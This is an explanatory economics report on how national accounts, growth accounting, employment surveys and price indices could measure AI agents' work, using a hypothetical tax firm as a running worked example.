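The SNA is a set of recommendations, and each country decides when to apply a new edition. The UN Economic and Social Council's resolution on the 2025 SNA, passed without a vote on June 10, 2025, did not change any country's figures. An IMF release reposted by EACCNY encourages countries to implement the standard by 2029–2030. In 2026, the UN's SNA web page still offered the 2025 text only in a pre-edit version.

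The US accounts still followed the 2008 SNA as of March 2026, according to Santiago Calderón. The BEA is first publishing experimental estimates of data assets and asking for comments, as it did before it began counting software and research as investment. In Britain, adoption is a separate decision for the National Statistician. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statisticians Committee for Advice on Standards for Economic Statistics papers* (2025) show that the advisory committee reviewed its earlier advice in January 2025, including advice on departing from international guidance, to inform that decision.

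Elsewhere, some offices are at an early stage. CISSTAT's *Session 4* (2025), a program from the statistical committee of the Commonwealth of Independent States, lists talks at a September 2025 meeting by officials from Belarus and Russia on first steps and prospects for the new standard. Azerbaijan's talk covered its experience with the 2008 edition and what it would need before adopting the new one.

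Until a country switches to the new rules, the old ones apply to what its firms do with agents. In the United States, if the tax firm organizes its client files to train an agent, the work is still a running cost, whereas a database it makes for sale can count as investment. Countries will switch in different years. A country that counts in-house data as investment will have a higher GDP than a neighbor that has the same activity but doesn't count it yet, and anyone comparing how much the two have gained from AI will have to adjust for the difference.

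## Should AI agents be counted as labor or as capital?

The tax firm's agents never appear on its payroll, no matter how it pays for them. The six preparers drop out of the labor figures and nothing replaces them there, although the firm still prepares 5,000 returns.

Economists disagree about whether AI agents should be counted as labor or as capital. For total factor productivity (TFP), the dispute is only about terminology, but for labor productivity, the choice can change measured growth from healthy to slightly negative.

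### The case for capital

The firm pays its $60,000 to the agents' provider, and the agents receive none of it. Part of the money pays engineers, who are ordinary workers, and the rest covers computing power or stays with the owners. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the people who build and run AI services in the US were paid about $11 billion in 2025, out of $164 billion of revenue. That is a rough first guess, but even if the true figure were three times as high, most of the revenue would still be a payment for computing power and models.

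Ownership is a stronger reason than the lack of a wage to count AI agents as capital. Unpaid work can still count as labor, as when labor statistics count a daughter who works unpaid in her parents' bakery as employed. The United Nations' *Capital account*, a draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, defines an asset's economic owner as the institutional unit that can claim the benefits of using it because it accepts the risks. For an AI agent, the firm or the provider fits that description.

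The draft lists footballers' contracts among possible assets, because a club can transfer its exclusive right to a player's services to another club. But the asset is the contract, and the player still earns wages and counts as a worker. When accountants record an AI agent as an asset, there is no separate worker to count.

Bontadini and colleagues work out the capital view in the most detail. They treat AI as a composite of software, data and computing power, which already have categories in the accounts. In their model, one sector makes AI capital and the rest of the economy uses it. AI can replace workers in both, including the people who write the next generation of AI. They think these effects fit existing economic models well enough and that the hard part is measurement.

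US productivity statistics follow the same view in practice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics captures AI use implicitly, through its measure of software as capital, according to its web page *Productivity and Super Intelligence* ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). The agency also measures the services that firms buy, so a long license would count as capital and a monthly subscription presumably as a purchased service. A free tool would count as neither, and its effect would show up in TFP.

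General definitions of capital only partly help to classify AI agents. Martin, Nakamura and Soloveichik (2024) define capital as any asset that people expect to provide value in a future period. That covers a trained model, but it also covers human capital, meaning people's skills, so it doesn't distinguish machines from workers. The paper also describes capital as every productive resource other than labor and intermediate inputs, but applying that requires already knowing what counts as labor.

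### Horses and mules

National accountants already count some non-human workers, such as draft animals, as capital. The United Nations draft groups them with dairy cattle, sheep kept for wool, and animals used for transport, racing or entertainment. Buying one is investment, and the fall in a horse's value as it ages is depreciation. Cattle raised for slaughter are more like inventory, because they yield their product only once. The 2025 edition moves working animals to a new heading, natural capital, but buying one still counts as investment.

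A plough horse earns no wage and does work that people with spades could do. It counts as capital because of who owns and manages it and because it is useful year after year, regardless of how closely its work resembles a person's.

Classifying agents as labor because they replace thought, whereas horses replaced muscle, would mean reclassifying a good deal of existing capital. *AI and the Economy* (2026) uses a similar distinction to argue that AI is a form of "synthetic labor", even though firms may own and accumulate it like capital. In its account, earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort and complemented thinking, while AI replaces cognitive work itself. But payroll software also took over mental work that clerks used to do, and accountants recorded it as software.

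The US accounts, however, had not adopted the SNA's recommendation, as Soloveichik (2021) explains in *Tracking Cultivated Assets in Measures of Capital*. When a business bought a horse, they recorded output for the seller and an intermediate input for the buyer, so the purchase had no net effect on GDP. They did not record a horse that a farm bred for its own use, although horses and mules were an important source of power on farms in 1929, when the accounts begin. Today the accounts treat a business's payments for agents by the token much as they treated horse purchases.

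Classification choices affect productivity figures. Ball, Soloveichik and Mosheim (2015), in *Long‐Lived Working Animals As Capital Assets*, reclassified dairy cows, breeding cows and other long-lived working animals as capital. That raised measured output in every year, but by more in the earlier years, so output growth fell. This accounting change alone lowered measured total factor productivity growth from 1.42% to 1.38% a year.

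### Digital labor as a third factor

Farach, Cambon and Spataro (2025), in *Evolving the Productivity Equation*, propose counting "digital labor", the ability of AI systems to do cognitive work autonomously, as a factor of production alongside capital and human labor. Firms create it through investment, as they do capital, but it performs tasks as a worker does, and others can copy it cheaply, as they can knowledge. Farach et al. agree with the capital side about who is paid, since digital labor gets no wages and its "compensation" is the owner's return on investment.

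Scalability is the first property Farach and colleagues rely on. They argue that a trained model can serve a million users at almost the same cost as one. This is much less true of the work the model does, because a chip working on one tax return is not free to work on another. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the computing behind American AI cost about $219 billion in 2025, and they assume that roughly half of it went to answering users' requests. As Farach and colleagues acknowledge in their comparison of the three factors, many people can also use ordinary software at once, and national accounts already count it as capital.

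They also stress that AI can improve with use, whereas a lathe never sharpens itself, a remark they borrow from the economist Robert Hall. A coding assistant might learn from its users' corrections, for example. But they add that this takes suitable data and human guidance, which someone has to pay for. When a vendor trains a better version, the accounts can record the work as the vendor's investment. Other kinds of capital grow too. The United Nations draft records the growth of a young fruit tree as work in progress and moves the tree to fixed assets when it starts to bear fruit.

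Depreciation can easily account for how quickly agents become obsolete, as it does for a one-year license. Rapid obsolescence therefore doesn't justify a separate category either, though Farach and colleagues offer it as a reason for one.

The best argument for treating AI agents as a factor separate from labor and capital is the history of human capital. In the middle of the 20th century, Gary Becker and Theodore Schultz persuaded skeptical economists to treat education and skills as a kind of capital. By 1992 a standard growth model included human capital as a separate input, which made it much better at explaining differences between countries' growth. A separate term for agents might be similarly useful. However, this work did not change GDP, and the national accounts still do not record people's skills as an asset. The analogy therefore supports adding agents as a variable in research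 more than adding them as a factor in the accounts.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat artificial labour as an input separate from physical capital and human labor. It does workers' tasks, but its income goes to owners who can reinvest it. They use this input to study when automation can pay for its own expansion without drawing on workers' savings, which automation may itself erode. In their model, more artificial labour always increases the savings that owners can put into further automation, but it may raise or lower workers' income. Grouping artificial labour with either workers or machines could easily hide that difference. The model is theoretical and not yet supported by data.

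### If the line stops being clear

Korinek and McKelvey don't classify AI agents as either labor or capital. They consider the standard accounts adequate for now because AI is still a small input. But they expect that the boundary between "capital being used up" and "an agent producing output" may blur as AI systems become more capable, which is partly why they propose a separate AI GDP alongside the usual one.

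They base this on a difference between AI and earlier technologies. Better chips and free online services complemented people, so their benefits depended on human time and attention, which limited how wrong the statistics could be. AI could substitute for people, and if it does so across most kinds of work, that limit disappears.

Under the SNA, a mill that runs all night without staff is still the miller's capital, and a firm's agents would still be its capital if they did nearly everything. The worry that agents blur the boundary between labor and capital therefore seems misplaced as a description of the accounting rules. But the figures could become less useful as agents do more of the work. Calling agents capital does little harm while they do a few percent of it, but if they did half, "output per hour worked" would describe very little of how the economy produces things.

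Coyle and Poquiz argue that AI has begun to break down the fairly stable distinctions between capital, labor and TFP that growth accounting needs. In their example, a newspaper uses AI to write routine articles and keeps a few editors to check them. A different factor of production now does the same task, and the editors stay in the same occupational category although their jobs have changed. Coyle and Poquiz list the "agentic workforce" among the new problems for statisticians and warn that figures for software spending will only partly measure it.

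### One calculation under different labels

Growth accounting, which Robert Solow set out in 1957, divides output growth into the parts that each input explains and a remainder:

TFP growth = g(Y) − [s(L) × g(L) + s(K) × g(K) + s(A) × g(A)]

g is a growth rate and s is a share of total costs. Y is output, L is human labor, K is capital other than agents, and A is agents. The method uses cost shares because it assumes that firms pay for each input what an extra unit adds to output. Under that assumption, 1% more of an input that makes up 5% of costs raises output by about 0.05%.

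Suppose output grows 3% in a year. Human labor makes up 60% of costs and doesn't grow, other capital makes up 35% and grows 2%, and agents make up 5% and grow 40%. (These are logarithmic growth rates, which are close to ordinary ones when small. The 40% for agents is an ordinary increase of 49%.) The inputs account for 0 + 0.7 + 2.0 = 2.7 points of growth, which leaves 0.3 points for total factor productivity (TFP).

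| Percent or percentage points | Agents as capital | Agents as labor | Agents as a third factor | Agents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From human labor | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From other capital | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| From agents | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |
| TFP growth | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Labor productivity growth | 3.0 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Labor share | 60 | 65 | 60 | 60 |

TFP growth is the same under all three labels because the formula multiplies each input's growth by its own cost share, however the input is classified. So the arithmetic of growth accounting holds up better than Coyle and Poquiz suggest, as long as statisticians can measure what agents cost and how fast their work is growing.

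Labor productivity, by contrast, depends on whether agents count as labor. If they are capital, labor doesn't grow, and output per unit of labor rises by the full 3%, with 2.7 points coming from people having more capital to work with. If they are labor, they make up 5/65, or 7.7%, of labor costs, so total labor grows by 7.7% of 40%, or 3.1%. Output grows by only 3%, so labor productivity falls by about 0.1%.

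The classification also changes how much each factor contributes to measured growth. If agents count as capital, capital accounts for 2.7 of the 3 points of growth and labor for none. If they count as labor, labor accounts for 2 points, even though people worked no extra hours.

Counting agents as labor also requires a unit of measurement. According to Highfill and Samuels, the joint productivity accounts of the BEA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics sort workers by industry, age and education and record their hours and pay. An agent has no age or schooling, so statisticians would need another way to convert its work into labor. The tax firm's $60,000 of agents would count as three-quarters of an $80,000 preparer if measured by cost, but as six preparers if measured by the work they took over.

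| How the tax firm counts its agents | Preparers, including agents | Returns per preparer |
|---|---|---|
| Not as labor | 4 | 1,250 |
| As labor, by cost | 4.75 | 1,053 |
| As labor, by work replaced | 10 | 500 |

By the last method, the firm is exactly as productive as before it rented any agents, although it now spends $420,000 less. The worked case avoids this problem by weighting agents by their cost. Statisticians would have to deal with it directly in employment figures.

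Leaving agents out of the accounts distorts growth figures more than putting them in the wrong category. In the worked case, omitting them raises the unexplained part of growth from 0.3% to about 2.3%, or to 2.2% if statisticians assign the agents' 5% of costs to other capital. A reader would conclude that the economy had become much better at using its resources, when it was using far more of a resource that nobody had counted. Farach and colleagues worry about this error when they describe AI as buried in TFP, but recording agents in any category, including capital, would fix it.

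Omitting an input can substantially change estimates of what drives growth. In *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S*, Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026) counted the data that firms produce for their own use as an asset. This raised the contribution of IT-related capital to US GDP growth between 2002 and 2024 by about one-third. The comparison with agents is imperfect, because counting data production as investment raised measured output as well as inputs.

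An error in the agents' growth rate would also matter more than the choice of label. If their work grew 60% rather than 40%, it would account for 3 points of growth, and TFP would fall by 0.7%. If it grew only 20%, TFP would rise by 1.3%. If part of the vendor's fee reflects market power, the 5% cost share overstates what agents add to output, and some growth that belongs to TFP is attributed to agents.

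### How easily agents replace people

Someone might still argue that an input so good at replacing workers deserves to be called labor. Replacing workers is nothing unusual for capital, though, since combine harvesters did it to reapers. Economists measure how readily firms swap two inputs with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2 and agents become 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 2% more agents per worker. Bontadini and colleagues use σ to link prices to incomes:

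ln(s(A) / s(L)) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(w / r)

The left side is the income of AI capital relative to that of workers, w is the wage, and r is the rental price of AI capital. At the tax firm, agents earn their owner about 19 cents for each dollar of wages. Suppose agents become half as expensive relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, the 19 cents falls to 13, because the firm uses only slightly more agents and pays much less for each. If σ is 1, it stays at 19 cents. If σ is 3, the firm uses so many more agents that their owner earns 75 cents per dollar of wages.

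The formula works for any kind of capital, and a high σ does not turn capital into labor, though it does affect workers. In Edhan and Hellman's model, adding artificial labour lowers total labor income if it replaces people easily enough and otherwise raises it. Labor income can also grow while the labor share falls. For example, if agents raise output from $100 to $120 and workers' share drops from 60% to 52%, workers earn $62.40 instead of $60.

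In *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026), the economist Joel Prakken classes agents as capital that is a near-perfect substitute for certain workers, and so takes σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, to be very high in some occupations. Since the price of agents is falling fast, firms should shift toward them more than proportionately, and labor's share of income should decline. Prakken considers such a decline the surest sign that firms are adopting agents, but had not found one in US data through early 2026.

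The labor share depends on whether agents are counted as labor or as capital. Before the tax firm used agents, 80% of its value added went to its preparers. With agents, the preparers' share is 32%, counting the provider's income as well. If agents' income counted as labor income, the labor share would be 38%. If the agents also cost as much as the six people they replaced, it would still be 80% and would not show that anyone had lost a job. Counting agents as labor would therefore hide the change that the labor share is best suited to show, at least where agents are expensive.

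The opposite case has some force where people and agents are interchangeable. Someone who wants to know how much tax preparation gets done, and by whom, could reasonably add the two together. Edhan and Hellman similarly combine human and artificial labor into a single average, which is close to a weighted sum when each easily replaces the other. But as Farach and colleagues point out, AI replaces people in some tasks and helps them in others. The tax firm's agents replaced six preparers and made the other four more productive. No single label for the agents would fit both effects, so it is better to estimate substitutability task by task than to use it to decide whether agents are labor or capital.

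### If agents could keep what they earn

The argument for counting AI agents as capital depends more on law than on technology. An agent could become far more capable than any preparer and still be capital, because its income would go to its owner. This reason would no longer apply if the law let agents own money.

Suppose the tax firm could hire agents directly and pay them the $60,000, and the agents spent $40,000 of it on computing and electricity from domestic suppliers. If accountants treated the agents like employees, the $60,000 would be wages, and the tax firm's value added would be $1 million. The computing and electricity would count as household consumption, as a human preparer's lunch does. GDP would be $1.04 million instead of $1 million, although the same machines would prepare the same returns with the same electricity.

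But accountants might treat each agent like a small company, since companies also own their income. The fee would then be revenue, the electricity would be an intermediate input, and GDP would stay at $1 million. So agents would have to be able to own income to count as labor, but that would not be enough. Accountants would also have to decide that an agent consumes things for its own sake, as a person does, rather than using them up to do its work.

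National accountants already face a milder version of this question with horses. The hay that a working horse eats is a cost of production, while a pet horse's food and stabling belong in household consumption. Soloveichik assumes that modern American farm horses are mostly pets. Counting their food and stabling as household consumption would have added more than $20 billion to measured farm output in 2017.

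## Can employment figures include AI agents?

The international definitions of work and employment cover only people, so labor statisticians don't have to decide whether an AI agent is more like a worker or a machine. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, convenes the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which sets these standards. The conference's *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization* (2013) defines work as any activity that "persons of any sex and age" perform to produce goods or services, and employment as work done for pay or profit. One hour of such work in the reference week is enough to count someone as employed, and people keep that status during a short absence such as sick leave. The conference set the threshold this low so that the figures would also cover casual and part-time work.

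The 2023 *Resolution to amend the 19th ICLS resolution concerning statistics of work*, from the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, aligned these rules with the classification for time-use statistics but did not change who counts as employed. Under both versions, only people can be employed or unemployed, so AI agents can be neither.

### What the US surveys record

The US government measures employment with two monthly surveys. One goes to households. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, it covers people aged 16 and over and counts each employed person once, however many jobs they hold. People are unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for it, and had made at least one active effort to find a job in the past four weeks. (Those on temporary layoff don't have to search.)

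The other survey goes to employers, about 122,000 businesses and government agencies according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Frequently Asked Questions*. It counts employees on payrolls, whom the bureau's *Employment Situation Technical Note* defines as those who received pay for any part of the pay period. Someone with two jobs counts twice.

When the tax firm lets six preparers go, it reports four employees instead of ten to the employer survey, which doesn't count the agents. The household survey doesn't count the agents either, and it classifies each of the six preparers by what they do next. One who applies for jobs is unemployed, one who retires leaves the labor force, and one who does a neighbor's taxes for a fee, for an hour a week, is still employed. The employer survey misses that last job because it leaves out unincorporated self-employed people.

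Statisticians could change the definitions to include agents, but the figures would lose most of their usefulness. Suppose the firm is in a town with a labor force of 1,000, of whom 50 are unemployed. If all six preparers look for work, the unemployment rate rises from 5.0% to 5.6%. If each agent session also counted as an employed worker, and the firm ran 120 sessions in the survey week, the labor force would be 1,120 and the unemployment rate would return to 5.0%, even though six more people were out of work. Idle agents would also be hard to classify, since they are always available for work but never look for it.

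### How many agents is one agent?

A headcount works for people because nobody can copy a person. The tax firm could count its agents as one subscription, or as three agents if one collects documents, another fills in the forms and a third looks for errors. If each return opens a new session for each of those roles, the firm runs 15,000 agents a year. All three counts are accurate. A session could also start ten copies of itself to search a client's receipts and shut them down a minute later, or do the same work alone. The firm could even double its count at almost no cost by opening sessions that do nothing.

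Some executives have begun to talk about agents as part of the workforce. *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Bill McDermott, chief executive of the business software company ServiceNow, predicts 2.5 agents for every human in the near future. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amrita Ahuja, chief financial officer of the payments company Block, expects agents to appear on organization charts. Neither statement gives statisticians a usable count of agents. McDermott's ratio is a forecast, and "agents" could mean roles, licenses or sessions. Each box on an organization chart represents a role, regardless of how many copies of an agent fill it.

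Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, counts hours instead. By August 2026 its interactive agents logged six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. The ratio is no guide to other firms, because Anthropic is an AI developer that has rebuilt its work around its own product and is hardly typical. But hours are a better unit than a headcount, because ten agents that each run for six minutes and one that runs for an hour both make one agent-hour.

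### One year's work in different units

Agent-hours are hard to count because it is hard to decide when an agent is working. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person's input. The length of a session therefore depends partly on how fast people reply. When employees have to wait, such as when a machine is broken, the time counts as hours worked. This is reasonable because the employer is paying for time that the employees can't spend elsewhere. But a waiting agent uses very little computing power, and the chips can serve other customers in the meantime.

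The choice can change the answer greatly. Suppose each of the tax firm's preparers works 2,000 hours a year, so a return used to take four hours. With agents, the four remaining preparers work 8,000 hours a year in total, and the firm still does 5,000 returns. The agents run for 30 minutes on each return, but a session stays open for six hours on average, mostly waiting for a preparer to answer a question or approve a form.

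| Method | Agents' hours | Full-time preparers | Returns per hour, people and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | – | – | 0.63 |
| Agent-hours, running time | 2,500 | 1.25 | 0.48 |
| Human-hour equivalents | 12,000 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Agent-hours, open sessions | 30,000 | 15 | 0.13 |

The same agents are worth 1.25 preparers if statisticians count running time and 15 if they count open sessions. Before the firm had agents, it did 0.25 returns per hour, so its productivity has nearly doubled by the first count and roughly halved by the second. Counting running time also makes the agents' hours depend on the model's speed. If the vendor releases a model that needs 15 minutes per return instead of 30, their hours fall by half, as if the firm had dismissed half of them, although they do as much as before.

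Human-hour equivalents, the hours people would have needed for the same work, come closest to what most people mean when they ask how much work agents do. But they require estimating what would have happened without agents. The 12,000 hours in the table are based on the firm's old pace. If preparers with the latest ordinary software could do a return in three hours, the firm would need 15,000 hours without agents, and the agents would replace 7,000 hours, or 3.5 preparers. The estimate will also get harder to make once hardly anyone prepares returns without agents, because statisticians won't have a current human pace to compare with.

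Tokens are easy to count because vendors bill for them, but there is no natural way to convert them into units of labor. A model that reaches the same result with half the tokens has done the same work. More text also does not necessarily mean more work that anyone uses. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents write.

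Completed tasks are a better measure when the tasks are fairly uniform, as tax returns are. Even then, a firm may give its agents the simple returns and leave the difficult ones to people. Most office work doesn't divide into uniform tasks, and an agent could log a customer's complaint as one task or as ten. To add up different tasks, statisticians would need to weight them, most obviously by price, but then they would be measuring output again.

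### Whether firms use AI, and how much

Labor statistics can still show how firms' use of agents affects people. If the tax firm had kept all ten preparers and cut them to 16 hours a week, neither employment nor the official unemployment rate would have changed. But the household survey would classify preparers who wanted full-time work as part-time for economic reasons, and U-6, the broadest US measure of underused labor, would include them.

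Occupations are harder to follow. Goldschlag writes in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the household survey, which covers more than 65,000 households, is too small to track a group such as programmers aged 22 to 25. He proposes adding occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which draw on millions of unemployment insurance records. Washington state already requires employers to report occupation codes in those records. The codes would show that the firm has fewer tax preparers, but not how the remaining four jobs have changed.

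The household survey doesn't ask about AI, but the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey does. It found that 18% of US firms were using AI in February 2026. In late 2025 the bureau broadened its question from AI use "in the production of goods and services" to use in any business function. The reported rate jumped from 10% to 17%, which could be mistaken for a boom in adoption.

In the UK, the ONS found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from 12% in September 2023. This is about twice the American figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the British one leaves out the smallest firms and counts robotics as an AI technology. Goldschlag reports estimates from 9% to 78% for the share of American businesses using AI in 2025, with the highest from a survey of senior executives. In Britain, 55% of employed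 people told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, which suggests that many use it without their employer reporting it.

All of these figures show whether firms use AI, which economists call the extensive margin. For agents, the intensive margin, which is how much firms use AI, matters more. Once most firms report using AI, the adoption rate can hardly rise, however much work moves to agents.

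Weighting firms by size helps a little. Fewer than 6% of US firms regularly used AI in 2018, but they employed 18% of workers, according to figures that Brookings cites. The ONS recently began asking British firms how extensively they use AI. Among firms with ten or more employees that use AI, only 10% described their use as extensive, and 15% said that more than half their staff used AI in their daily work. Large firms were more likely than small ones to use AI at all, but less likely to use it extensively. They were also much more likely to be unsure of the extent of their use, which is a bad sign for the method because large firms employ so many people.

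An adoption rate based on a yes-or-no survey counts all firms that use AI the same, however much they use it. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *BLS Data, School Phone Bans, and AI’s Effects on Labor Markets* (2026), OpenAI found that firms at the 95th percentile used about six times as many tokens as the median firm. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the ratio was 16.

Asking firms what they spend on AI would be an improvement, and the Census Bureau planned a question on AI expenses for the 2025 wave of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. But the survey's results come out after a long delay. In mid-2026, the latest available data were for 2023.

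### Asking about tasks and time

Coyle and Poquiz want labor force surveys to ask which tasks people do, how long they spend on each and which technologies they use. Brookings similarly recommends asking workers or employers which tasks AI automates and which it assists with. The Census Bureau has asked firms similar questions in a supplement to its business survey. Among firms that used AI, 44% used it to help workers with their tasks, 10% to replace tasks and 11% to create new ones. Of those that automated tasks, 71% said they had automated only a small number.

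Such questions add to the burden of answering surveys, and only 10 to 15% of the businesses in each panel of the Census Bureau's survey already respond. Goldschlag also notes that workers may not know that their software contains AI.

A survey of workers would also miss tasks that only AI agents do, however well its questions were worded. The four remaining preparers would report checking returns and calming difficult clients, but nobody would report filling in the forms, so the firm would seem to have stopped doing that task. Statisticians would have to give employers the same list of tasks and ask who or what now does each one.

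Time-use surveys, in which people record how they spend their day, could measure how long a task takes with and without AI. Brookings suggests expanding the American Time Use Survey to do so. An unofficial survey modeled on the government's household survey found in late 2024 that 27% of workers had used generative AI at work in the past week, and that the technology saved time equal to 1.4% of all work hours.

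Coyle and Poquiz support using time-use data, but describe current surveys as infrequent, coarse and poorly connected to production statistics. Agents weaken that connection further. A tax preparer who supervises five agents for an hour would record one hour of checking, and one who goes to lunch while an agent finishes a return would record lunch. A time diary can show how much human time a return now takes, but data on the agents' share of the work has to come from another source.

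### An index built from token counts

Providers already know how much their customers use AI, so measuring that use would not require a survey. Brookings proposes using this data to build a Generative AI Intensity Index, an idea it takes from the policy group SeedAI. Providers would convert their counts of tokens or queries into a common unit, the "Normalized Token Equivalent", which would also cover other output such as images. They would then group the totals by customers' industry and region, and remove identifying details before sharing them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the rules for measurement and confidentiality. If use surged in legal services, for example, a government could prepare for changes in the demand for lawyers before those changes appeared in the employment figures.

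The index would be much faster than any survey and would measure the intensive margin directly. But providers may not know which industry a customer belongs to. Goldschlag points out that statisticians classify each business location by industry, while a provider may know only the company that pays the bill. He suggests that providers share customer information with statistical agencies, which could match it to their own business records under strict legal protection. That would improve the classification but lose much of the privacy advantage, because the agencies would learn which firms buy AI.

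The company that pays for the tokens may not be the one that uses the agents, either. If the tax firm's vendor builds its agents on another company's model, the model company sees a software firm buying tokens, and the index could attribute none of that use to tax preparation. The index would also miss firms that run a free model on their own computers.

A firm can sometimes be identified even after names are removed. If one company does most of the AI work in an industry in a small state, the published total nearly reveals how much AI that company uses. The Census Bureau already withholds about 28% of the state-level figures in its business survey to protect confidentiality. If the scheme were voluntary, a provider could also withdraw whenever the figures became commercially awkward.

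Even a complete index would count tokens rather than work. Suppose the tax firm's agents use 2 million tokens per return, or 10 billion a year. If a better model needs only 1 million per return, the firm's token use falls by half, although its agents prepare as many returns as before. The unit is "normalized" for differences between kinds of models, but it is unclear how anyone would adjust it for a model that does the same work with fewer tokens. The index would probably be good at showing which industries are suddenly using more AI, but a poor measure of how many people's work that use amounts to.

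### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Politicians have shown more interest in layoffs. In a bipartisan letter in early 2026, US senators urged the statistical agencies to count the hires, job postings and layoffs that result directly from a business's use of AI. Goldschlag proposes collecting similar data by adding questions to the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which already collects monthly counts of hires, quits and layoffs from employers. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. By mid-2026, there were two other bills in Congress to bring the government's work on measuring AI together in an AI Workforce Research Hub, which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also calls for.

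Counting layoffs would miss much of what agents do to employment. The tax firm could go from ten preparers to four by laying off one and not replacing two who retire and three who leave for other jobs, and its disclosure would show only one AI-related layoff. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports that interviewees at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic interviewed only its own customers, so they may not be typical, but a firm that can shrink without layoffs has good reason to do so.

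The other difficulty is determining whether AI caused a layoff. An employer cutting staff because of weak sales may prefer to credit AI, which sounds modern, while one that has replaced people with AI may prefer not to mention it. Even honest employers will find the cause harder to identify over time. If the tax firm adopts agents, then reorganizes its office and buys new software, it can't easily tell which of these changes made a later layoff possible. Goldschlag expects employers' assessments to be useful for a while and then get worse. He thinks workers are even less able to explain why a layoff happened.

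Even if every firm reported honestly, the system would miss some layoffs. Suppose a second tax firm in the same town uses no agents. When the first firm cuts its price to $116, the second loses half its clients and lays off four preparers. AI caused those layoffs, but the second firm could truthfully report that its own use of AI had caused none.

Statisticians could link existing records instead of asking employers for reasons. Goldschlag proposes matching firms' answers about AI use to payroll records, so that statisticians can compare hiring and departures at firms that use AI with those at firms that don't. Employers must also report new hires to state directories within 20 days, and adding those reports would reveal a drop in hiring much sooner than payroll records alone. But firms that use AI differ from others to begin with, and tend to pay higher wages. The comparison would also count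 the second tax firm's four lost jobs among the losses at firms without AI, which would make agents look better for employment than they are.

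## How can the price and quality of agents' work be measured?

After adding up different tasks by price, statisticians must separate changes in price from changes in the work itself to compare one year's total with the next. When the tax firm replaces six preparers with agents and passes the whole saving on to customers, its price per return falls from $200 to $116 and its sales fall from $1 million to $580,000. Whether its real output also falls depends on the deflator, the price index used to adjust sales for price changes.

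### One price cut, four growth rates

If statisticians treat the agent-made return as the same service as the old one, they record a 42% fall in its price. They divide $580,000 by 0.58 and get $1 million at last year's prices, so real output is unchanged, which is consistent with the firm still doing 5,000 returns. If they treat the agent-made return as a new product with nothing to compare it to, they record no price change, so the deflator stays the same and real output falls by 42%.

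They could also decide that the two returns are comparable but differ in quality. Customers may miss the meeting with a preparer and value the new return at $30 less, so the fair comparison would be between $116 and $170. Or the agents may make fewer mistakes, which could make the new return worth $20 more.

| How statisticians treat the agent-made return | Price change | Real output | Change in real output |
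|---|---|---|---|
| Same service as before | −42% | $1,000,000 | 0% |
| New product with no comparison | none | $580,000 | −42% |
| Worth $30 less to customers | −32% | $850,000 | −15% |
| Worth $20 more to customers | −47% | $1,100,000 | +10% |

For a simple tax return, the first row is probably closest, since the tax office accepts or rejects the form whoever filled it in. But the choice can depend on how a price survey is worded. A firm asked for its price for "a household return" reports a 42% cut. If the survey item is "two hours with a preparer", the firm no longer sells it, and statisticians have to find a replacement.

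The public tax office has no price to report, and its costs fall by more than half when it makes the same switch. If statisticians deflate those costs with an index of wages and software fees, neither of which has changed, the office's measured real output falls by the same proportion. They could avoid this by counting tax returns instead.

### How statisticians allow for quality

The simplest deflator is a matched-model index. Statisticians follow the price of each product from month to month and average the changes, so a new product joins the comparison only in its second month. This works for bread but works badly when quality improves mainly through new products, because a vendor can replace an AI model with a much better one at the same price and the index will not change.

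Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured how much this matters for AI. Between January 2025 and July 2026, matched-model methods put the fall in the price of a token at about 7% a year. Zhu then tried a hedonic index, which uses a regression to hold quality constant:

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

Capability is a single number for each model, which Zhu estimated from 4,605 scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. β is the extra that sellers charge for a more capable model, and the month effects measure how prices changed for models of the same capability. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms, but the models also became more capable, and that gain was worth 0.58 a year at the market price for capability. The quality-adjusted change is therefore 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51, a fall of about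 40% a year. The 95% interval for the fall is wide, from 10% to 59%.

Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. The prices of models already on sale hardly changed in those months. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall.

Statisticians often have no sale price for software that a firm writes for itself, so they use an input-cost deflator, based mostly on programmers' pay. If pay rises 3% and coding agents let each programmer write twice as much software, the cost of a program roughly halves, excluding the agents' fee. But a deflator based on pay alone rises 3%, so real investment leaves out the extra software. The BEA adjusts its index for programmers' productivity, though it has to decide how large the adjustment should be.

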